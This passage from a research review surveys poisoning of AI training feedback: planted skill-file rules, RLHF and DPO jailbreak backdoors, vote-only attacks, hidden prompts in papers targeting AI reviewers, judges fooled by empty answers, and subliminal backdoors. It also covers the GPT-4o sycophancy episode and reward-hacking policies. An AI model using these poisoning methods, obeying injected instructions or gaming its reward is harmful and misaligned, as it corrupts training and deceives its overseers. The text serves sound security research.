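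This attack succeeded on SpreadsheetBench 31.7% to 61.7% of the time under SkillOpt, depending on the model. Koh and colleagues also tried it on SpreadsheetBench and got no activations on 120 triggered workbooks. Their version seems to have been weaker, since it added only the trigger and a direct request to write the phrase. When Luo, Wang and Shu demonstrated the action without explaining the rule, their average success rate under SkillOpt was 6.1%. Koh and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that SkillOpt resists the full attack.

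In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker contribute finished records in which the planted behaviour appears to have solved a problem. When three of 30 records came from the attacker, the behaviour entered the skill file in 546 of 600 trials on the SkillClaw system and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill. The attack worked more often when more records repeated the behaviour. In one series of 25 trials per setting, it succeeded five times with one planted record, 21 times with two and every time with three.

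Their results also depended on the critic's task. Advice to disable safety checks entered SkillClaw's file in 146 of 150 trials but Trace2Skill's in 28 of 150. Trace2Skill was analysing failed attempts in that experiment, and turning off a check rarely looks like a fix for a failed spreadsheet task. The researchers examined only the text of the files, not whether agents later acted on it.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing such results. Zhang and colleagues ran this attack nine times on Trace2Skill, and the system rejected the planted records every time. They also tested *SkillJack*, another attack through planted records. Across both attacks and two systems, only three of 36 attempts put the complete behaviour into a skill. The samples are small, and the researchers were comparing these attacks with their own, but the difference from the earlier results suggests that success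 depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the system and writes the records.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that turning records into skills can hide an attack. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the planted records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills extracted from them. Part of that drop may be harmless, because 65 records produced 264 skills, and some of those skills may not contain the malicious step. Deleting the records did not reliably remove the attack. The skills triggered it in ten of 25 test tasks before the deletion and in eight afterwards. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes how coding agents can copy a planted pattern into each new skill they write, so that it remains after someone removes the original skills.

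The published success rates measure different things and don't rank the attacks:

| Study | What the attacker supplies | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Tasks and reference answers | Payload on a triggered task | 100% on SearchQA, 0% on SpreadsheetBench |
| Luo, Wang and Shu | Requests to the agent | Planted action and a correct result on a triggered task | 45.6% on SkillOpt, 51.1% on Trace2Skill |
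| Chen and colleagues | Finished task records | Planted behaviour in the skill file's text | 91.0% on SkillClaw, 61.5% on Trace2Skill |
| Ying and colleagues | Finished task records | The system selects a skill that a detector flags | 56.2% on SkillX, 89.2% on Anything2Skill |
| Wang, Lou and colleagues | Correct but unusual solutions with warnings | The planted rule disrupts ordinary tasks | 59.1% on maths problems with GPT-4o |

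## Votes and rankings: how much an attacker can do without writing critiques

The attackers who planted phrases, forged scores or corrupted reference answers all supplied text that a model would later read. A developer could try to prevent this by discarding the text and keeping only votes, such as a thumbs-up for one answer or a choice between two. Researchers have measured attacks on votes more thoroughly than attacks on critiques, and their results provide a baseline for judging how much more control an attacker gains by writing critiques.

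### How a vote reaches the policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, each comparison consists of a request x, the answer that the annotator chose (y_w) and the one they rejected (y_l). Developers train the reward model r to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the reward model puts the chance that an annotator prefers the first at 73%. The policy then writes new answers, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely while limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

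Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss but replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where the constant β controls how strongly training ties the policy to the reference model. Each vote then changes the policy's probabilities directly.

With either method, a vote only makes an answer more or less likely. It contains no words for the policy to learn, so an attacker has to get them from somewhere else.

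### A jailbreak backdoor from mislabelled comparisons

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used existing requests and model-written answers to plant the first universal jailbreak backdoor. This is a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind, including on topics absent from the poisoned data. Earlier backdoors in language models produced narrower behaviour, such as negative comments about one chosen name.

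Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. To simulate this, they took about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset, added the trigger to some of the requests, and swapped the labels for those requests.

Rando and Tramèr found that a few poisoned examples could mislead a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They measured its accuracy as how often it gave the safer of two answers the higher score. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced accuracy on requests with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. Poisoning 5% reduced it to 28%. On requests without the trigger, accuracy stayed near 74% even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a test that didn't include the trigger would not have revealed the attack.

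Corrupting the final policy took about ten times as many examples. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. Poisoning 3% was enough if training made two passes instead of one, though the backdoor was then weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only requests about one topic, such as murder, but then the backdoor mostly stayed within that topic.

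The two thresholds differ because the attacker labels the reward model's training data but doesn't control what the policy writes during reinforcement learning. A high reward for harmful answers does nothing until the policy produces one. Suppose the policy would comply with a triggered request once in 1,000 attempts. With 212 triggered prompts and one attempt at each, it has a 19% chance of writing at least one harmful answer for the reward model to reinforce. With 2,127 prompts, the chance is 88%. Extra poison also makes the reward model more confident in its mistake. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the thresholds also differ because the whole process has to tolerate wrong labels, since honest annotators often disagree.

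Their attack depends on developers reusing the annotators' prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. If developers wrote new prompts, the policy would never encounter the trigger during that stage. The researchers also assumed that nobody checks the labels.

The 5% figure isn't a fixed threshold. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used angry phrases as triggers and targeted only violent requests. With 1% of the data poisoned, two small models trained with PPO gave harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests that contained angry phrases they had not seen in training. But the models also gave harmful answers to about 22% of normal requests, and the researchers had tuned the training settings on a version of the attack. These differences make the two studies hard to compare directly.

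### Fewer votes, chosen with more knowledge

DPO has no separate reinforcement-learning stage in which the backdoor could fail to take hold. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues attacked DPO with the same dataset and the same kind of trigger in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025). They found that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons could be enough if the attacker picked the right ones.

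To find those comparisons, they first trained a model on clean data. They then ranked all the comparisons by how strongly that model favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, and poisoned those at the top. GPT-4 rated how harmful the final model's answers were, from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 on requests with the trigger:

| Poisoning rate | Random choice, 2 passes | Ranked choice, 2 passes | Random choice, 5 passes | Ranked choice, 5 passes |
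|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, poisoning a well-chosen 0.5% of it did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. After two passes, the well-chosen 0.5% had almost no effect, so the result depends on long training as well as careful selection.

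To select comparisons, an attacker would also need the complete dataset and a clean-trained copy of the victim's model, which few attackers would have. The copy matters because the most useful comparisons differ between models, and the top-ranked ones for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. An annotator who sees only their own assignments would be closer to the random case, where the attack needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data. Without a trigger, even the ranked attack had to poison 25% of the data to match what random choice achieved with 50%, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider that impractical.

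Some attacks on preference data let the attacker do more than vote. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 models trained with DPO under two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds a trigger to 3% of the requests and rewrites the preferred answer to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump. The average rise in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point for one model to 82 for another. Larger models were not consistently safer. Results also varied widely between names for the same model. After the attack, Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla 6 percentage points more often and Trump 86 points more often.

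In the other attack, the attacker adds a trigger to 5% of the requests and swaps the labels without changing the answers. On requests with the trigger, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points when helpfulness was the target, while honesty scores fell by at most 12 points when honesty was. Swapping labels can only favour the worse of two existing answers, so the attacker needs pairs that differ in the quality being targeted.

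A model can still learn a fairly general rule from votes. In another test, Fu, Sharma and colleagues added a year to every request. They poisoned every example marked 2024 or 2025, which together made up 3% of the data, and left those marked 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in training.

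*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added poisoned comparisons to make a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably, and poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) introduced RankPoison, which selects the rankings to flip so that the trained model writes longer answers.

### One user, a coin flip and 200 votes

An ordinary chatbot user has less access than any of these attackers. They can write prompts and vote on the replies, but can't edit an answer or see the rest of the data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, tested what such a user could plant in a model.

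The user can vote only on answers the model writes, so they first have to get it to write the planted one. They give the model a true statement and a false one and ask it to flip a coin to decide which to repeat. They upvote the response if it repeats the false statement and downvote it if it repeats the true one. In a stronger version, the user ends the prompt with the question they expect other people to ask.

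The coin flip keeps both answers likely. If the model almost never gave the false answer, the user would have little to upvote, and if it always did, training would have little left to change. GPT-5 repeated the planted statement 43% of the time, and two 7-billion-parameter models did so 47% and 68% of the time. The coin flip therefore also works on a much stronger model, although the researchers trained only the two small ones.

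In the main experiments, the researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the Zephyr-7B model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. They then removed the coin-flip instruction and tested whether the model would choose the planted answer over an honest one.

The researchers planted three kinds of content. The first was claims about "wags", an animal they had made up. The model chose the planted answer 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after the basic attack and 65% after the stronger version. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The third kind was insecure code that skips the check on a website's security certificate, which the model chose 53% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

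When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for other kinds of training.

After the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions. But when asked an open-ended question about wags or the financial news, it gave its original answers, even after training on 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. The planted claims appeared only after training on 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, and then in just 16% of answers. The *LLM Hypnosis* poster gives 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the news.

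Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier because the model could already write it both ways and only its preference had to change. The formulas for self-distillation predict the same asymmetry.

### How realistic is the attack?

The forced-choice test may exaggerate how far the planted claims spread. Like the coin-flip prompt, it shows the model two statements, one of them planted. A model could learn to pick the planted statement whenever it sees both without learning to state it unprompted, and the open-ended results suggest that this is largely what happened.

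The researchers built the poisoned examples with a program and assigned the votes automatically, without real users. They trained small open models for less than an hour, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. A company could also search fairly easily for prompts that dictate two answers and ask for a random choice, and it could limit how many votes it uses from each account.

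The training method made a large difference. The model chose the planted claim about 11% of the time when trained with DPO, compared with 65% when trained with KTO. With DPO, it wrote the claim in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the DPO result comparable to the KTO result.

Whether 200 votes would matter among millions depends on what the other votes are about. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites earlier theory by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. That seems to contradict the finding about dilution. The two may describe different situations, since honest users have no reason to vote on wags, and their votes on other subjects would do little to cancel the planted ones. An attacker who wanted to change answers on a popular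 subject would have to outweigh the votes of people who care about it.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

Even without an attacker, users' votes have contributed to a harmful change in a deployed model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

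OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The votes were only one cause of the problem. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes combined to produce it, and that ChatGPT's memory feature made it worse. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good.

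This episode shows that a company can give votes enough weight to change a widely used model, and then miss the change before release. The votes came from ChatGPT's users in general, so the episode isn't evidence that one person could steer it. Filtering out dishonest votes wouldn't have helped, since the users presumably did like the answers they upvoted.

### What text adds to a vote

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 200 votes carry at most 200 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-letter critique carries about as much as those votes can. Training doesn't use all of that information, but the comparison shows how little an attacker can specify with votes alone.

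Yang, Xu and Lai give this limit a mathematical form for DPO, using a simplified kind of policy. They represent each answer as a list of numerical features, and show that flipping one label always changes the training gradient by

β × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer).

The two answers in a pair fix the direction of the change that a flip makes, so the attacker decides only whether to flip. To reach a target policy exactly, the attacker has to cancel a gradient g, which takes at least ‖g‖ / (2β) flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. With β = 0.1 and a length of 20, that is at least 100 flips. Some targets are impossible to reach because no combination of the available pairs points in the right direction.

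In practice, attackers get around this limit by writing prompts as well as voting. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the user puts a false claim in the prompt, the model copies it into an answer, and the user's vote reinforces that answer. This method is much weaker than writing the training examples directly. An attacker with direct access to the training data, using the same number of poisoned examples, got the model to produce the planted falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. The user with only prompts and votes couldn't achieve this for the invented animal or the financial news, even with ten times as many examples.

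That comparison concerns an attacker who writes answers, not critiques. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared critiques with votes using the same model, target and number of poisoned examples. The advantages of a critique therefore have to be inferred from how each training method uses it.

One advantage of written feedback over votes is precision. An upvote for a long answer that recommends an app makes every word of the answer more likely, including those the attacker doesn't care about. In self-distillation, a reply that asks for Fernleaf, the invented app from the earlier example, mainly raises the probability of that name. To target the name with votes alone, an attacker would need many answers that mention it but differ in other ways.

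A critique can also state a rule that votes could convey only through examples. To use votes to teach a model to skip a security check for one software library, an attacker needs answers about that library, with and without the check, and enough other data to keep the habit from spreading. A critique can specify the library, the check and the exception in one sentence. If a model reads that sentence while editing a system prompt or a skill file, the rule could take effect after one edit, even if the agent had never behaved that way.

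This advantage is smaller in the offline stage of a feedback-conditional policy and in the simplest form of self-distillation. Both train only on answers the model has already produced, so an attacker who writes feedback is limited to those answers, as a voter is.

Removing the written feedback would stop attacks that give instructions to a model that reads it. It would not stop Rando and Tramèr's backdoors or the coin-flip attack, because their triggers and false claims are in the prompts. To stop those, a developer would have to control who writes the prompts and who gives the feedback, or use training methods that tolerate some flipped labels.

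Votes are also harder to inspect than critiques. If a critique praises an answer for naming a particular app, a reviewer can at least see what the critic wanted, but a vote for the same answer could reflect its tone, length or accuracy.

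## When the text being judged gives instructions to the judge

A developer who distrusts users and annotators can have a model write the critiques or cast the votes. But the model has to read the text it is judging, and an outsider may have written part of that text. If an instruction hidden in that part changes the model's judgement, an attacker can influence training without writing any feedback or altering the dataset.

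### An attack in two steps

Suppose a developer trains a policy to summarize web pages. The policy writes four summaries of each page, and a critic reads the page and comments on each summary. An attacker who owns one of the pages has hidden an instruction to the critic in it. The critic obeys and writes a different critique than it otherwise would have. The developer then trains the policy on that critique, or on a score that comes with it.

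Hidden text that simply asks the critic for praise would achieve little, so the attacker needs an instruction that depends on the response. Suppose the critic would normally score the four summaries 3, 5, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the hidden text makes the critic give all four a 10, a method such as GRPO has no differences to learn from. Suppose instead that the text makes the critic give a 10 only to summaries that name the attacker's product, and that only one of the summaries that would have scored 6 does so. The average becomes 6, and that summary's lead over the average grows from 1 to 4.

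With written critiques, the attacker can also try to choose the critic's words. Getting a distinctive phrase into the critiques of the right summaries could be enough to attack a feedback-conditional policy. An attack on self-distillation would need a sentence that changes what the teacher copy prefers.

In a training run with 50,000 critiques, if 0.5% concern pages with the hidden instruction and the critic follows it 80% of the time, 200 critiques are poisoned. That equals the number of poisoned votes in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. But if only one summary in ten mentions the product, 20 of them link the phrase to the product.

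### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some researchers have already tried the first step on AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported such instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reported 18 such papers.

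The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny type. Some asked for a purely positive review or told the reviewer not to mention weaknesses. One asked AI readers to recommend the paper for its impact, rigour and novelty. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, one of the papers had been online since December 2024.

There may have been more such papers, because these counts cover only those posted publicly. Anyone can download the source files that authors upload to arXiv and see the commands that hide the text, whereas conferences receive PDFs, according to *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025).

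A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). But a co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended the hidden text as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it.

ICML rejected that defence. In a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* page on 11 July 2025, it called such prompts scientific misconduct and compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICML had found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted. Because the conference was about a week away, it did not reject those papers, but it reported them to its board.

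The 2026 rules were stricter. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion. If the prompt produces a positive AI-written review, ICLR holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids prompt injection and allows the conference to reject all of an author's submissions over one case, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

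Neither Nikkei Asia nor ICML reported that the hidden text had changed a decision, but experiments show that such text can change scores. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) hid instructions in four languages in about 500 accepted ICML papers and found substantial changes in an AI reviewer's scores. In one attack described in *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), the attacker first tests the instruction on a stand-in reviewer and rewrites it after each review, stopping if the paper gets a 10.

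The critic's own instructions also matter. In an informal test, Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. A training critic told to find faults might therefore be harder to manipulate into giving praise, though it could still follow a hidden instruction to include a certain phrase.

### Choosing the words of a review

Conference organizers then used the same weakness to catch reviewers using language models. ICML hid an instruction in every paper submitted for 2026, telling any language model that reviewed the paper to include two phrases. The organizers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They searched for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models.

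Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, broke the rule. The organizers had a person check every flagged review and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the 506 reviewers involved. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

This is the most direct evidence that an instruction in the judged text can determine specific words in a written critique. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, the hidden instruction worked more than 80% of the time on most leading models. We can't calculate a success rate from the 795 reviews because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model. But the phrases often stayed in the reviews that people submitted, even though the method was public for almost the whole review period.

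The inserted words can look so ordinary that someone reading the critiques would have little reason to notice them. NeurIPS, a third large machine-learning conference, used the same method in 2026 with phrases such as "The claims of the paper", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, found the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents. He initially rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had put the text there.

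The organizers' instruction was harmless and applied to every review of a paper, but an attacker would want the critic to use the phrase only for responses with a certain feature. The ICML tests don't show how often models would follow such a conditional instruction.

### Empty answers that earned a reward

A judge's mistakes can also affect training when nobody plans an attack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind the fake-feedback attack) found this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as judge. The judge received the question, the smaller model's answer and a correct reference answer. It replied YES or NO, which became a reward of 1 or 0.

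During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers tested the finished model on 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were similar opening phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

The researchers then tested 12 judges on ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", using five sets of questions. This table gives the share of empty answers that each judge accepted. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any single empty answer on any one set of questions.

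| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
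| Master-RM 7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Even models that other researchers had trained to check answers, namely Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM, could fail badly on a particular input. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 87% of a set of competition maths problems.

The policy earns more reward from an empty answer than from a real attempt when the judge accepts the empty answer more often. If 40% of its real answers earned a reward, the policy would do better with an empty answer that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the time, but not with one that GPT-4o accepted 15% of the time. On problems the policy almost never solves, though, even a judge with a low error rate could reward empty answers more often than real attempts.

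Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the reference answer, giving too little weight to the answer they are supposed to check. Consistent with this explanation, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 87.6% to zero on school maths problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

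Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts cut the same model's error rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects, but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on school maths.

To fix this, the researchers trained a new judge on 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 empty ones. To make the empty examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it an incorrect answer. The new 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of empty answers and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

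Most of this improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model on the same 160,000 examples without the empty ones, reduced the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the empty examples did more for the worst-case error rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

None of the ten test inputs appeared in the new judge's training data, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues don't report using the new judge to repeat the training run that collapsed. That would be a harder test than ten fixed inputs, because a policy in training keeps producing new answers and training reinforces whichever ones earn a reward.

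### From JudgeDeceiver to the current picture

*JudgeDeceiver* (2024) was the first attack to use optimization to find an injection for a model judge. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies. The judge picks the best of several responses, one of which the attacker controls. The attacker can't see the others, so the attacker writes stand-ins for them.

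An algorithm then searches for a string of tokens to add to the attacker's response. The string has to make the judge choose that response, work wherever the response appears in the list, and read naturally enough to escape detection.

The attack succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four open models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten injection. Strings optimized on the small Llama 3 model also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4. An attacker could therefore prepare an injection on a free model without access to the developer's judge. Three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of the injections.

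Later studies in the review suggest that newer or commercial judges are also vulnerable, but that how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the set-up. In a 2025 comparison of four kinds of injection, average success rates were 50% to 68% on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A committee of seven different models lowered the rate to between 10% and 19%.

Another 2025 study tested 15 attacks on 12 models. Changing only the judge's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Judges of translations and other text tasks were easier to fool than judges of maths and logic. The researchers also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba. Ordinary attacks failed, but optimized text followed by a long irrelevant passage raised the average subscores it gave from about 1.5 to more than 6.

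A 2024 study found that adding short phrases to a text inflated its absolute score more easily than it changed the result of a comparison with another text. This gives developers a reason to prefer comparisons, although the JudgeDeceiver attack succeeded against a judge that compared responses.

Most of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. In the more recent ICML tests, leading models still often followed instructions hidden in a document. But the phrases ICML asked for were harmless, and a model that includes them might still refuse to inflate a score.

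### From a critique into the weights

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether an instruction in the judged text can pass through a written critique and into the weights of a trained policy. None of the attacks that Al Masoud and colleagues compare covers both steps.

The nearest evidence for the second step comes from an attack on the rubric, the written criteria that a judge applies. The attacker edits the rubric so that the judge still does well on benchmark tests but makes worse choices in a target area. Such edits reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. A policy trained with DPO on the judge's choices acquired the judge's bias. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals.

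That experiment shows that a corrupted judge can pass its bias on to a policy. However, the attacker edited the judge's own instructions, which would usually require access to the developer's system, and the policy learned from choices between answers, with no written critiques. The policy in the collapsed run by Zhao, Liu and colleagues also received no written critiques, only a YES or NO.

In Luo, Wang and Shu's query-only attack on skill files, text in the attacker's requests led a model to write the planted rule into the file. This came close to the full route, but the weights didn't change.

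A critic that obeys a hidden instruction could write the same critique as a malicious annotator, and the two would affect training in the same way. The main uncertainty is how much of the instruction reaches the critique. A critic that writes short, general comments may leave it out, as SkillOpt's analyst left out exact values from spreadsheets.

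## Planted behaviour that later clean training strengthens

A critic that obeys hidden instructions on a few web pages still writes honest critiques of all the others. Experiments on other kinds of training give little reason to expect that this honest majority, or a later round of clean training, would stop the poisoned critiques from having an effect. In some experiments, clean training made the planted behaviour stronger. None of them trained a model on written critiques, so applying their results to critiques is an inference.

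### Counting poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in both. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

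In a separate experiment, later training on clean text did weaken a backdoor. The researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

The rule about numbers also has exceptions. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that can, for example, make a model fonder of Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so doubling the number of poisoned examples did not strengthen it when their share stayed at 40%.

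In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained the model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each of these, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Their results therefore can't show what the poisoned examples would have done without those refusals.

### When clean examples create the backdoor

Clarke and colleagues tested poisoned examples alone and found that they could be almost harmless until clean examples were added. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies containing nothing but numbers, so the training data had no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. It never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was Michael.

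Next, they added 100,000 number lists for users with other names or no name, which the original model had written without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had required, the rate of German answers stayed at zero, so the clean lists didn't help merely by making training longer. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers.

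With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when either none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. A repeat with newly generated data peaked at 46%, with 35% poisoned, so the position and height of the peak are uncertain.

The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 requests from Michael to name a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 answers to James and Alice that used bird names still in use, the rate rose to 72%. However, the judge model was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a second model that the judge had counted as 19th-century, and only 56% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

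A small image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, then tested whether the patch would also make the network misclassify other digits. With 500 poisoned pictures, the network classified 10% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 61%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6%, so clean data strengthened the patch's effect only when it resembled the poisoned data.

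### Reward hacking and inoculation prompts

One of the experiments involved *inoculation prompting*, a technique that developers use to make models safer. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique, which changes the prompts in flawed training data so that they explicitly ask for the flaw. For instance, if some examples contain code that cheats on tests, the developer adds an instruction to hard-code the answers so that the tests pass. The model can then learn to cheat when asked, and should be less likely to cheat otherwise. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without a substantial reduction in how well they learned wanted skills.

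Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. After training without an inoculation prompt, 54% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, for example by encouraging something dangerous. After training with a prompt describing the model as malicious, 11% were misaligned when the model was tested without that prompt and 53% when it was tested with it. The model had still learned the behaviour, but showed it mostly when the prompt was present. At a higher learning rate, the inoculation prompt gave no protection.

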